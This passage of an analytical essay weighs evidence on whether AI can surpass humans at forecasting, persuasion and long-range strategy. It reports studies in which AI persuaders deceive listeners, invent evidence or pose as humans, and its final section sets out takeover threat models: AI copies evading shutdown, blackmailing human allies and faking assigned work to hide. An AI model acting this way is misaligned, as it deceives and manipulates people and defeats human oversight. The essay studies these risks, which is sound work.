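Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it would also have held if AI systems were on their way past the human level, because they would have to reach that level first. In July, Alexander expected the answer to become fairly clear within a year. If AI forecasters kept improving at the recent rate, they would be well ahead of the best humans by then, while a long plateau at the human level would favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

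A plateau in the bots' skill would be hard to recognise quickly. With 99 questions, the spring result had a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +2.4, or about 3.6 points either side of the average. Narrowing this to one point either side would take about 1,300 questions, because halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The change between spring and summer was about one point, which is too small to show whether the bots have stopped improving.

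### How little markets added to simple models

The best evidence for a low limit comes from *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and two colleagues at Yahoo. It compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. The markets were only slightly better. The Las Vegas betting market for professional football was 3% more accurate, according to Messy Matters' *Prediction Without Markets*, and the advantage for films' box office takings was about 6%.

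The football model used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records. Bettors also knew about injuries, tactics and the weather, and had money at stake. If all this improved accuracy by only 3%, perhaps most of the remaining error was irreducible.

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that the figure sounds smaller than it is. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on home advantage had improved the forecasts by 0.8 percentage points. The betting market added another 0.4, a respectable gain given that it is half the improvement that came from knowing how good the two teams were.

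He also argues that sport is unusually unpredictable because its organisers want it to be. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, since people wouldn't pay to watch a contest with an obvious winner. Goel and colleagues had considered this objection and found that the markets' advantage over the model stayed small even in games between a winning team and a losing one. But even a lopsided football game is much less certain than many questions about world affairs, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

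Forecasters do get further on such questions. The sports markets improved on the Brier score of always saying 50% by about 0.04, while the Metaculus Pros improve on it by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros still have an error of about 0.12. The football study can't show how much of that error is irreducible. A market and a model might also score about the same because both lack the same insight, even if better forecasts are possible.

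### Carrying a chess measurement into forecasting

Alexander tried to estimate how much room forecasting has to improve by assuming that AI will improve on humans by as much as some earlier advance did. His most ambitious comparison is with chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, starting it one pawn down would have been enough to put humans ahead again. Engines can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Top human play must therefore be at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect, and Alexander rounds this up to three because engines may still be improving.

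He then converts pawns into forecasting skill. A three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. For forecasting, he replaces the champion with Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, and the average grandmaster with the Metaculus Pros. He scores forecasters on a scale where an average person gets 0, the Pros get 35 and perfect foresight gets about 100. He calculates that the best possible AI would score around 85 if its lead over Samotsvety were three times Samotsvety's lead over the Pros.

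To make this concrete, he imagines a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that will in fact happen. On average, the best possible AI would give that event a 62% chance. Two smaller comparisons gave him lower figures:

| Earlier advance used for comparison | Highest possible score | Average probability for events that happen | Pair of forecasts that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|
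| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% and 64% |
| Samotsvety over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 33% and 67% |
| Chess engines over top humans | 85 | 62% | 26% and 74% |

The last column, which isn't from Alexander, makes the size of the improvement easier to judge. Suppose the market gives each of 200 possible famines a 50% chance, and a well-calibrated AI gives 100 of them a 74% chance and the other 100 a 26% chance. About 74 famines in the first group happen and about 26 in the second, so the AI's average forecast for the famines that happen is (74 × 74% + 26 × 26%) / 100, or about 62%.

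A relief agency that can prepare for only 100 of these possible famines would be ready for about 50 that happen if it relied on the market, which doesn't distinguish between them. With the AI's forecasts, it would be ready for 74. Even the lowest comparison in the table would raise the number from 50 to 64. Moving from 50% to 62% would be a big improvement for anyone who has to choose among many risks.

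### Where the analogy is weak

Some readers of Alexander's draft objected that chess is an almost ideal domain for AI, because a program can learn it by self-play. Alexander agrees that self-play makes a superhuman chess program easier to train, but he is asking how far top humans are from perfect play, which doesn't depend on how easily a machine can learn. He is right to separate the two questions, since a better negotiating strategy could exist even if no machine could find it.

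However, the conditions for learning affect how close humans get to the limit, and chess and Go players have good conditions. Forecasters have measured their skill systematically for only about 40 years, and they may wait months to learn whether they were right, so we should expect them to be further below their limit than chess players are.

Irreducible error, by contrast, limits how far findings from chess apply to forecasting. Both chess players can see the whole board, so anything a player misses is there to be found. A forecaster may need to know what a president will decide next month before the president has decided. Chess can show how far human reasoning falls short when all the facts are available, but it doesn't measure how often forecasters lack the facts they need.

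The conversion from pawns also depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. The team's own track record suggests 50 on Alexander's scale, but one of his reviewers thought that 40 was more realistic. Adding three times its lead over the Pros gives very different limits:

| Samotsvety's score | Lead over the Pros | Limit, if top humans are three pawns short |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 55 |
| 45 | 10 | 75 |
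| 50 | 15 | 95 |

Alexander's estimate of 85 is towards the top of this range. With the reviewer's figure, the chess comparison gives about the same answer as the prediction market comparison, so the bold and cautious estimates differ mainly because of one team's disputed score.

The scale may not support this sort of addition anyway. Alexander got an estimate from the AI model Fable that perfect play is probably three to five pawns better than a human grandmaster. If the gap is five pawns and Samotsvety's score is 50, the limit for forecasting would be 125, which is higher than the score for perfect foresight.

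Using chess as the comparison also favors a high estimate of how far forecasting could improve beyond human skill. Machines showed that chess had a lot of this headroom, and it became a famous example partly for that reason. The same reasoning applied to tic-tac-toe would imply that forecasting has none. A fair estimate would draw on many domains, including dull ones where machines reached the human level and stayed there.

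Alexander puts the chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but the chess comparison adds little support. The superforecasters' lead over market prices is more useful evidence because it comes from forecasting itself, though it was measured on only 57 questions.

### Acting well without predicting well

We could not infer from a low limit on forecasting how much strategies could improve. Reeves doubts that AI forecasting will keep improving at its recent rate, but in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* he also thinks Alexander concedes too much to Narayanan and Kapoor on what would follow if they are right about irreducible error. In poker, for example, Libratus couldn't predict the next card any better than the professionals it beat, but it made better decisions with the same uncertain information.

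Chance still limits what better decisions can achieve. Suppose that the best diplomats reach a deal in 40 of 100 peace negotiations, and that 45 of the 60 failures have causes that nobody at the table could influence, such as a coup. Even a perfect negotiator would then reach a deal in only 55. The first claim in the negotiation example, that experts have missed better strategies, would be true here, but it would also be true if a perfect negotiator reached a deal in only 41.

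The forecasting results are slight evidence against the claim that negotiators have missed better strategies, since AI has matched a group of experts without clearly passing them. Suppose this outcome had an 80% chance if negotiators have missed better strategies and a 90% chance if they haven't. The probability that they have then falls from about 89% to 88%. The results are more encouraging for the second claim, that machines can find better negotiating strategies, because AI reached the level of skilled professionals in an open-world domain where there is no simulator and results come slowly. Suppose this had a 90% chance of happening by now if machines can find such strategies and an 80% chance if they can't. The probability that they can then rises from about 76% to 78%.

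The probability that such strategies would work when carried out stays at about 56%. To choose a strategy, a negotiator needs to know what would happen after each of several proposals, while forecasters in most contests predict only what will happen. Forecasters could also predict the result of each proposal, but those forecasts would be much harder to score, because if the negotiator makes one proposal, nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the others were right.

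## Persuasion, where people are the test

Persuasion researchers can compare alternatives, whereas negotiators see the result of only one proposal. The researchers randomly assign people to hear different arguments, then compare the groups' average opinions. This shows fairly well how each argument affects opinion, but scoring one argument reliably takes a lot of people.

### How many people one score takes

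Someone who has heard one argument for a tax can't forget it before hearing the next, so a clean test of the next argument requires a new person. People also respond very differently to the same words, so researchers have to average over many people to detect an argument's effect.

The rule of thumb from the lung fibrosis trial gives the number needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, each group needs about

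n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, a 3-point effect needs 16 × 900 / 9 = 1,600 people in each group. A 1-point effect needs 14,400.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for each person's opinion beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the unexplained spread falls to 18 points, and detecting a 3-point effect takes only 576 people per group. Comparing 1,000 strategies would still take 576,000 people, whereas AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about seven minutes.

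If researchers try each strategy on fewer people, luck has more influence on which one scores best. Suppose 1,000 strategies are equally good and researchers try each on 100 people, again with a standard deviation of 30 points. The luckiest strategy will typically score about 10 points above the average, roughly the whole effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI.

### Facts in large quantities

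One early result came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk to GPT-4 about conspiracy theories they believed. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that belief fell by 20% and that the drop persisted two months later, a far better result than earlier attempts had achieved. Arguing with facts is an old method, so the surprise was how well it worked. The study didn't include a human persuader for comparison, so a patient person with the same facts might have done equally well.

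Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
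|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

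The instruction to use facts was one of eight the researchers tested, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Two well-known techniques did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

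The claims also became less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

AI succeeded here by using facts, a method every campaigner knows. The models were less persuasive when given the plain instruction, which left them free to invent a better method.

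### Against paid and professional persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn money by persuading. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chatted with a persuader that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. They gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

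Claude's deception also cost people money. Quiz takers got 70.2% of questions right on their own, 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did. They unknowingly acted against their own interest, though the stakes were small.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. It also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally", which may explain part of its lead.

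The AI's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. In Go, by contrast, a position doesn't become harder to win because the program has used a trick before. People can also learn to resist in advance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that an exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training lowered by 42% the odds that an AI would persuade them.

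A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no significant overall lead over humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that results varied a lot between studies, largely because of context.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human opponents so far. The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Effects are measured in points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something unrelated.

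| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

For short text conversations, this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already close to the limit.

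The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by only one point, which could be due to chance. Go professionals made better moves after superhuman programs appeared, but debaters who see what the AI does still can't type fast enough to copy it. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second.

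When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is strong evidence that the AI won by using a known strategy faster and more thoroughly. An unknown strategy would probably have given it some advantage even at human length, unless that strategy needed a lot of words.

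Listeners may also make it easier for an AI to persuade them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

### Opinions, signatures and money

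Changing people's stated opinions may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, giving their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The eight strategies in that experiment again came from existing research. A combination of them worked best, raising signatures by 23.7 points. Facts about the issue, which had been the best way to change opinions, worked worst, raising signatures by 16.2 points. A search that scored strategies by how much they changed opinions could therefore pick a poor one for getting people to act.

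The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. But they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The AI increased signatures mostly among people who already supported the cause.

Signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice, but the study with the debaters also tested donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by 21 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more money is involved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with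 ChatGPT or with another person made no detectable difference, although ChatGPT was acting as an adviser, not a fundraiser.

Most of the effects also fade. In the 2025 study of political issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the debater study, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

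Lasting persuasion is much harder to search for because the effects fade. By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9, and each score takes months to get.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, reports a small experiment in which a chatbot shifted 53 people's judgements of moral scenarios, and the shift was larger two weeks later. This result would be among the most surprising in the field if a large study repeated it.

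### A persuasive chatbot in daily use

All these experiments put people into a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. They then secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

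After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Measured by support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The views of the rest shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject shifted no further. People in the group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

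Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But their chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, and at most once in a relevant session, so the study is a better test of what a cautious company might do than of how persuasive a chatbot could be over eight weeks. A negotiator can also raise the subject more easily than the chatbot could, because the delegates have come to discuss it.

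### Models that stand in for listeners

A program could test its replies on fewer people if it learned to predict their responses. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *reward model* on 56,283 real conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. AlphaZero uses its value network in a similar way, but the persuading AI looked only one reply ahead.

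The reward model made open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive with new people. A small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

The source of the 2.3-point gain is unclear. The reward model added only about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 points. The rest might come from better-chosen facts, or from some feature of the wording that nobody has described. If these experiments contain an overlooked strategy, it may be behind this unexplained gain, but choosing among a dozen replies to the same instruction is a very small search.

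A reward model is also least reliable when scoring surprising strategies. It is trained on conversations people have already had, and few of those would resemble a reply as unusual as Move 37. And because this model predicted opinions during the conversation, it couldn't be used to select arguments that still work months later.

Using a language model as the listener is even cheaper, and the model can output its belief after every message. This helps because, as *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) points out, a final yes or no doesn't reveal which message worked. However, a persuader can learn to exploit the model.

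Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A simulated juror started out 10% sure of guilt. Before training, one model raised the juror's certainty by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, it raised it by 86, but its claims with no basis in the evidence also increased from about one per case to more than six.

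In a real trial, a defence lawyer can object to invented evidence, but without one, people might be fooled too. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought they had heard lies. The simulated juror may therefore be a roughly accurate model of people in private conversations, where no lawyer objects, even if it is a poor model of a real juror.

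*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tests simulated customers against 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave the simulator each conversation up to a certain point and compared its next reply with the real customer's. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to be too pushy.

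Other simulated listeners make different errors. The models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave less weight to emotional appeals than people do, and more to signs of credibility. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one simulator barely changed how often it pushed back when the assistant challenged its opinion, while three others behaved more like real users.

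The most useful result for negotiation is that the reward model's choices worked on new people. Suppose this result was 90% likely if a machine's negotiating strategies would work when carried out, and 75% likely if they wouldn't. Then the probability that they would work rises from about 56% to 60%.

### Why no persuasive Move 37 has appeared

None of these experiments has clearly produced an effective method of persuasion that experts had rejected or never considered. The AI systems won mostly with facts, speed and confident wording, and sometimes with falsehoods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments, even though the technology is available to every political campaign and intelligence agency. Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, despite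 its laboratory results. Perhaps few new methods of persuasion remain to be discovered, or AI is not good at discovering them.

But these experiments could hardly have revealed such a method. Move 37 paid off about a hundred moves later, while the conversations in the 2025 study lasted seven turns on average. The participants were mostly strangers who had agreed to take part, and researchers usually supplied the strategies. Linch's broad sense of persuasion includes building relationships and inventing new ideologies, which researchers can't test in a nine-minute chat.

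Averages can also hide a method that has a large effect on a few people. If a strategy moved one person in a hundred by 50 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by half a point. With a standard deviation of 30, researchers would need 57,600 people in each group to detect that rise.

Ethics also limits the tests. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation in conversations with 10,101 people about finance, health and public policy, but they ruled out causing real harm. They found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well it persuaded, so researchers can't identify the most persuasive model just by counting known tactics.

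Researchers from Zurich got around the limit that consent imposes by secretly running AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts did better than about 98% of users. Even then, the trick that stood out was an old one. The accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor.

The limits of the experiments seem to better explain why no Move 37 has appeared. In the negotiation example, suppose the chance of seeing no new method by now was 85% if machines can find better strategies and 95% if they can't. Seeing none then lowers the probability that machines can find them only from about 78% to 76%. Someone who considers the experiments a fair test might use 50% instead of 85%, which would lower the probability to 65%. The probability that negotiators have missed better strategies stays at about 88% either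 way, because AI's advantage in these conversations came mainly from using familiar methods faster than any person can.

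## Takeover and long plans against people who respond

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain so much control that people could no longer stop or replace them. Persuading one person can take nine minutes, but a takeover would probably take many steps over months or years, and it would have to work against people who notice and respond. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so all the evidence about how an attempt would go is indirect.

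### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People who worry about takeover often reason from chess. A beginner playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, but he can be very confident that he will lose. They argue that, in the same way, we can't predict how a much smarter AI system would take control, only that it would succeed if it tried.

The argument shows that failing to imagine a plan is weak evidence that no plan exists. But the beginner's confidence comes from Stockfish's record of beating people in a huge number of games, all with the same rules and nearly all with equal forces. To predict the winner, one has to know whether the game can be won from the starting position and how much difference skill makes. A more skilled player can't beat a careful one at tic-tac-toe, and an engine that starts without its queen usually loses to a grandmaster who has time to think.

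### Why long plans might reward intelligence less

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that skill makes much less difference to long-term strategy than it does to chess. They assume that there will be an AI system far better than today's people in many fields, and that it may have long-term goals of its own, but they still don't expect it to have an overwhelming advantage over people who have AI tools.

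They call a goal short-term if it leads to something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense. It might involve setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

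Barak and Edelman first argue that the returns to intelligence fall as the horizon grows. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until they do no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in forecasts about a company or a country, because each depends on many people who are themselves hard to predict. In a chaotic system where a small error doubles every week, a forecaster whose measurements are 1,000 times more precise can see only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

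Their second argument is that training a system gets harder as tasks get longer. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts and a 100-step task about once in 38,000. The signal it can learn from therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A chess program has few legal moves to choose from and can go back to a position to try another one, but a real company can't be returned to an earlier state.

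Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks, and they doubt that such training would reliably produce long-term goals. For example, an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and collect easy rewards afterwards. But training that rewards each task separately would not teach it to give up reward on one task to gain more on later ones.

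Finally, they compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can simulate decisions and explain its suggestions in terms people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves can justify, and the company would have to trust it blindly for years. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world. If they are right, a company or government loses little by keeping people in charge.

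Chess is an awkward precedent for this comparison. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with an engine could beat an engine playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer added anything. People with AI tools have an advantage over AI alone only while they contribute something, so the comparison depends heavily on the first argument, that long-term strategy is unlike chess.

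### Plans with fifty steps

AI systems have built working exploits and out-argued champion debaters, so some of the individual steps in a takeover are plausible. But a plan has to combine these steps. If the steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the chance of completing the plan is found by multiplying the chances of success for each step.

| Chance of success per step | All 50 steps succeed | All 200 steps succeed |
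|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Less than one in a billion |
| 95% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

This supports Barak and Edelman's scepticism about elaborate plans, but it also exposes a gap in their first argument. Long horizons can make reliable execution more useful even as they make skill at prediction less useful. Suppose a human planner succeeds at 95% of steps and an AI system at 99%. Their chances of success differ by four percentage points on a single step, but their chances of completing 50 steps in a row differ by 53 points.

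Bad luck that no skill could prevent limits this effect. If it causes three of the planner's five failures in every 100 steps, even a perfect agent succeeds at only 97% of steps and completes the 50-step plan 22% of the time.

The obvious reply to the arithmetic is that a competent agent revises its plan as it goes. At 95% per step, suppose it can try again after a failure unless the failure exposes the whole plan. The chance of completing all 50 steps then depends on how often that happens:

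| Share of failures that expose the plan | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| All | 8% |
| Half | 27% |
| One in five | 59% |
| None | 100% |

When opponents respond, a larger share of failures can end the plan. If a bank blocks a suspicious payment, it stops one step, but if it also calls the police, it may stop all the others.

Another reply, from a reader who commented on the essay, is that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. This is a fair objection to the confident title. But the system also has to identify the right strategy without trying any out first. Ten independent attempts with an 8% chance each would give a 57% chance of at least one success. If people learned enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance, the total would never rise much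 above 15%.

### Army scores and machine learning since 2022

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about human leaders comes from the entrance tests of the Swedish army, which economists had matched with men's later careers. These are some of the figures:

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
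| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

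The same table contains evidence against them. Among chief executives, scores rise steadily with company size, as one would expect if bigger strategic problems rewarded intelligence more. The scores also show who gets a job, which isn't the same as who does it well. Medical schools select strongly for academic ability, while boards and voters select for many other things.

American evidence suggests that top cognitive ability is more common among chief executives than the Swedish result implies. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) quotes a study by Wai and Rindermann of 1,991 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Between 37.5% and 41% had attended elite schools that probably placed them in the top 1% for cognitive ability. Only about 7% of the heads of large Swedish companies would be in the top 1% if their ability varied as much as that of men in general. Attending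 an elite school is a rough measure of ability, since family money and connections help people get in, but the gap is big enough to make the Swedish result a weak basis for a general rule.

Another reader questioned how Barak and Edelman had sorted the occupations. Mathematicians and engineers may follow a programme for years before anyone knows whether it will work, while many executives think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. Even perfect data on people couldn't show what an agent far outside the human range would gain.

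Part of the essay's account of machine learning is out of date. In 2022 it described reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as having had "very limited success outside specific realms such as games". AI companies have since used it to train the models that write software and prove theorems. The exponential loss of signal is also less of a problem for a model that has already learned from human writing. If its chance of a dead end is 1% per step instead of 10%, it completes 61% of its 50-step attempts and has plenty of successes to learn from.

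But most of this success came from tasks whose results a program can check, and these are short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense. Even OpenAI's 88-hour effort on the Navier–Stokes problem counts as short-term, because a proof can be judged on its own merits. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a machine learning conference talk he published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan still considered AI much better at tasks with checkable results than at others. Success at checkable tasks is weak evidence about whether an AI system could plan a takeover.

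### Skill against resources on the chessboard

In an odds game of chess, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece, so these games measure how far skill can make up for missing resources. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and gave him a different advantage in each. It drew three and won the last. In 2020 Komodo started without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

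Engines have since improved at this. A version of the engine Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight, partly because its developers tuned it for odds games. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is far behind, it rates all its moves as about equally bad. The tuned version does better against people because it steers towards complicated positions where they are likely to make mistakes.

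Each chess player starts with 39 points of material besides the king, by the usual count of one point for a pawn and nine for a queen. Engines can now give top players a handicap of 2.4 pawns, about 6% of that total, and so can win with 94% of their opponent's forces. But a top player with time to think would beat an engine that started with half. Taken literally, odds chess suggests that an AI system running on a company's servers would lose to the world's governments and armies, because it has far less than half of what they have.

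Chess differs from an attempted takeover in several ways, and most of them favour the AI system. A chess player can't buy more pieces or recruit the opponent's, whereas an AI system might earn money, copy itself and recruit people. A chess player also sees every enemy piece from the first move, but people may not know that an AI system is working against them, since it could do useful work for years while it gathered resources.

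People can also switch off the computer, change the rules halfway through, or refuse to give the system access to anything important, none of which Nakamura could do.

### Takeover by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks a takeover might not need a surprising strategy or superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems that can do roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

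That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky argues that if so many skilled agents worked together against humanity, we would have "a civilization-level problem" even if none of them was smarter than a person.

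In 2026, running AI agents was still far too expensive for this. The startup Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running seven leading models as agents for 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026), or roughly $5.60 an hour for each. At that rate, one agent costs about $49,000 a year, and 300 million would cost about $15 trillion. A billion dollars would pay for around 20,000 agents, which could work as many hours as 90,000 full-time employees because they don't need to sleep. An AI company would pay less than the list price, and Karnofsky set his example around 2036, so he could still be right about the numbers.

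The copies would also need a place where people couldn't switch them off. Cold Takes suggests that they could pay or blackmail human allies to rent property and servers for them. They could also break into a company's own systems and make it look as if every copy were busy with its assigned work. They could then make money and develop weapons from such a base. Criminals and spies have long used similar methods, so defenders can prepare for these in a way they can't for an unknown strategy.

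The AI systems may not have to fight for access, because people are already giving it to them. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, however careful hospitals and courts may be. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. These figures don't show how much control AI systems have, because an official who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision.

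Karnofsky's argument starts from the explicit assumption that AI systems all over the world want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He leaves the reasons for later essays. His real disagreement with Barak and Edelman is about this assumption. Barak and Edelman expect people to have AI tools that help with defence, and believe that systems with only short-term goals can't join a rebellion. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems that people hoped to use for defence may be part of the rebellion, so a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help much.

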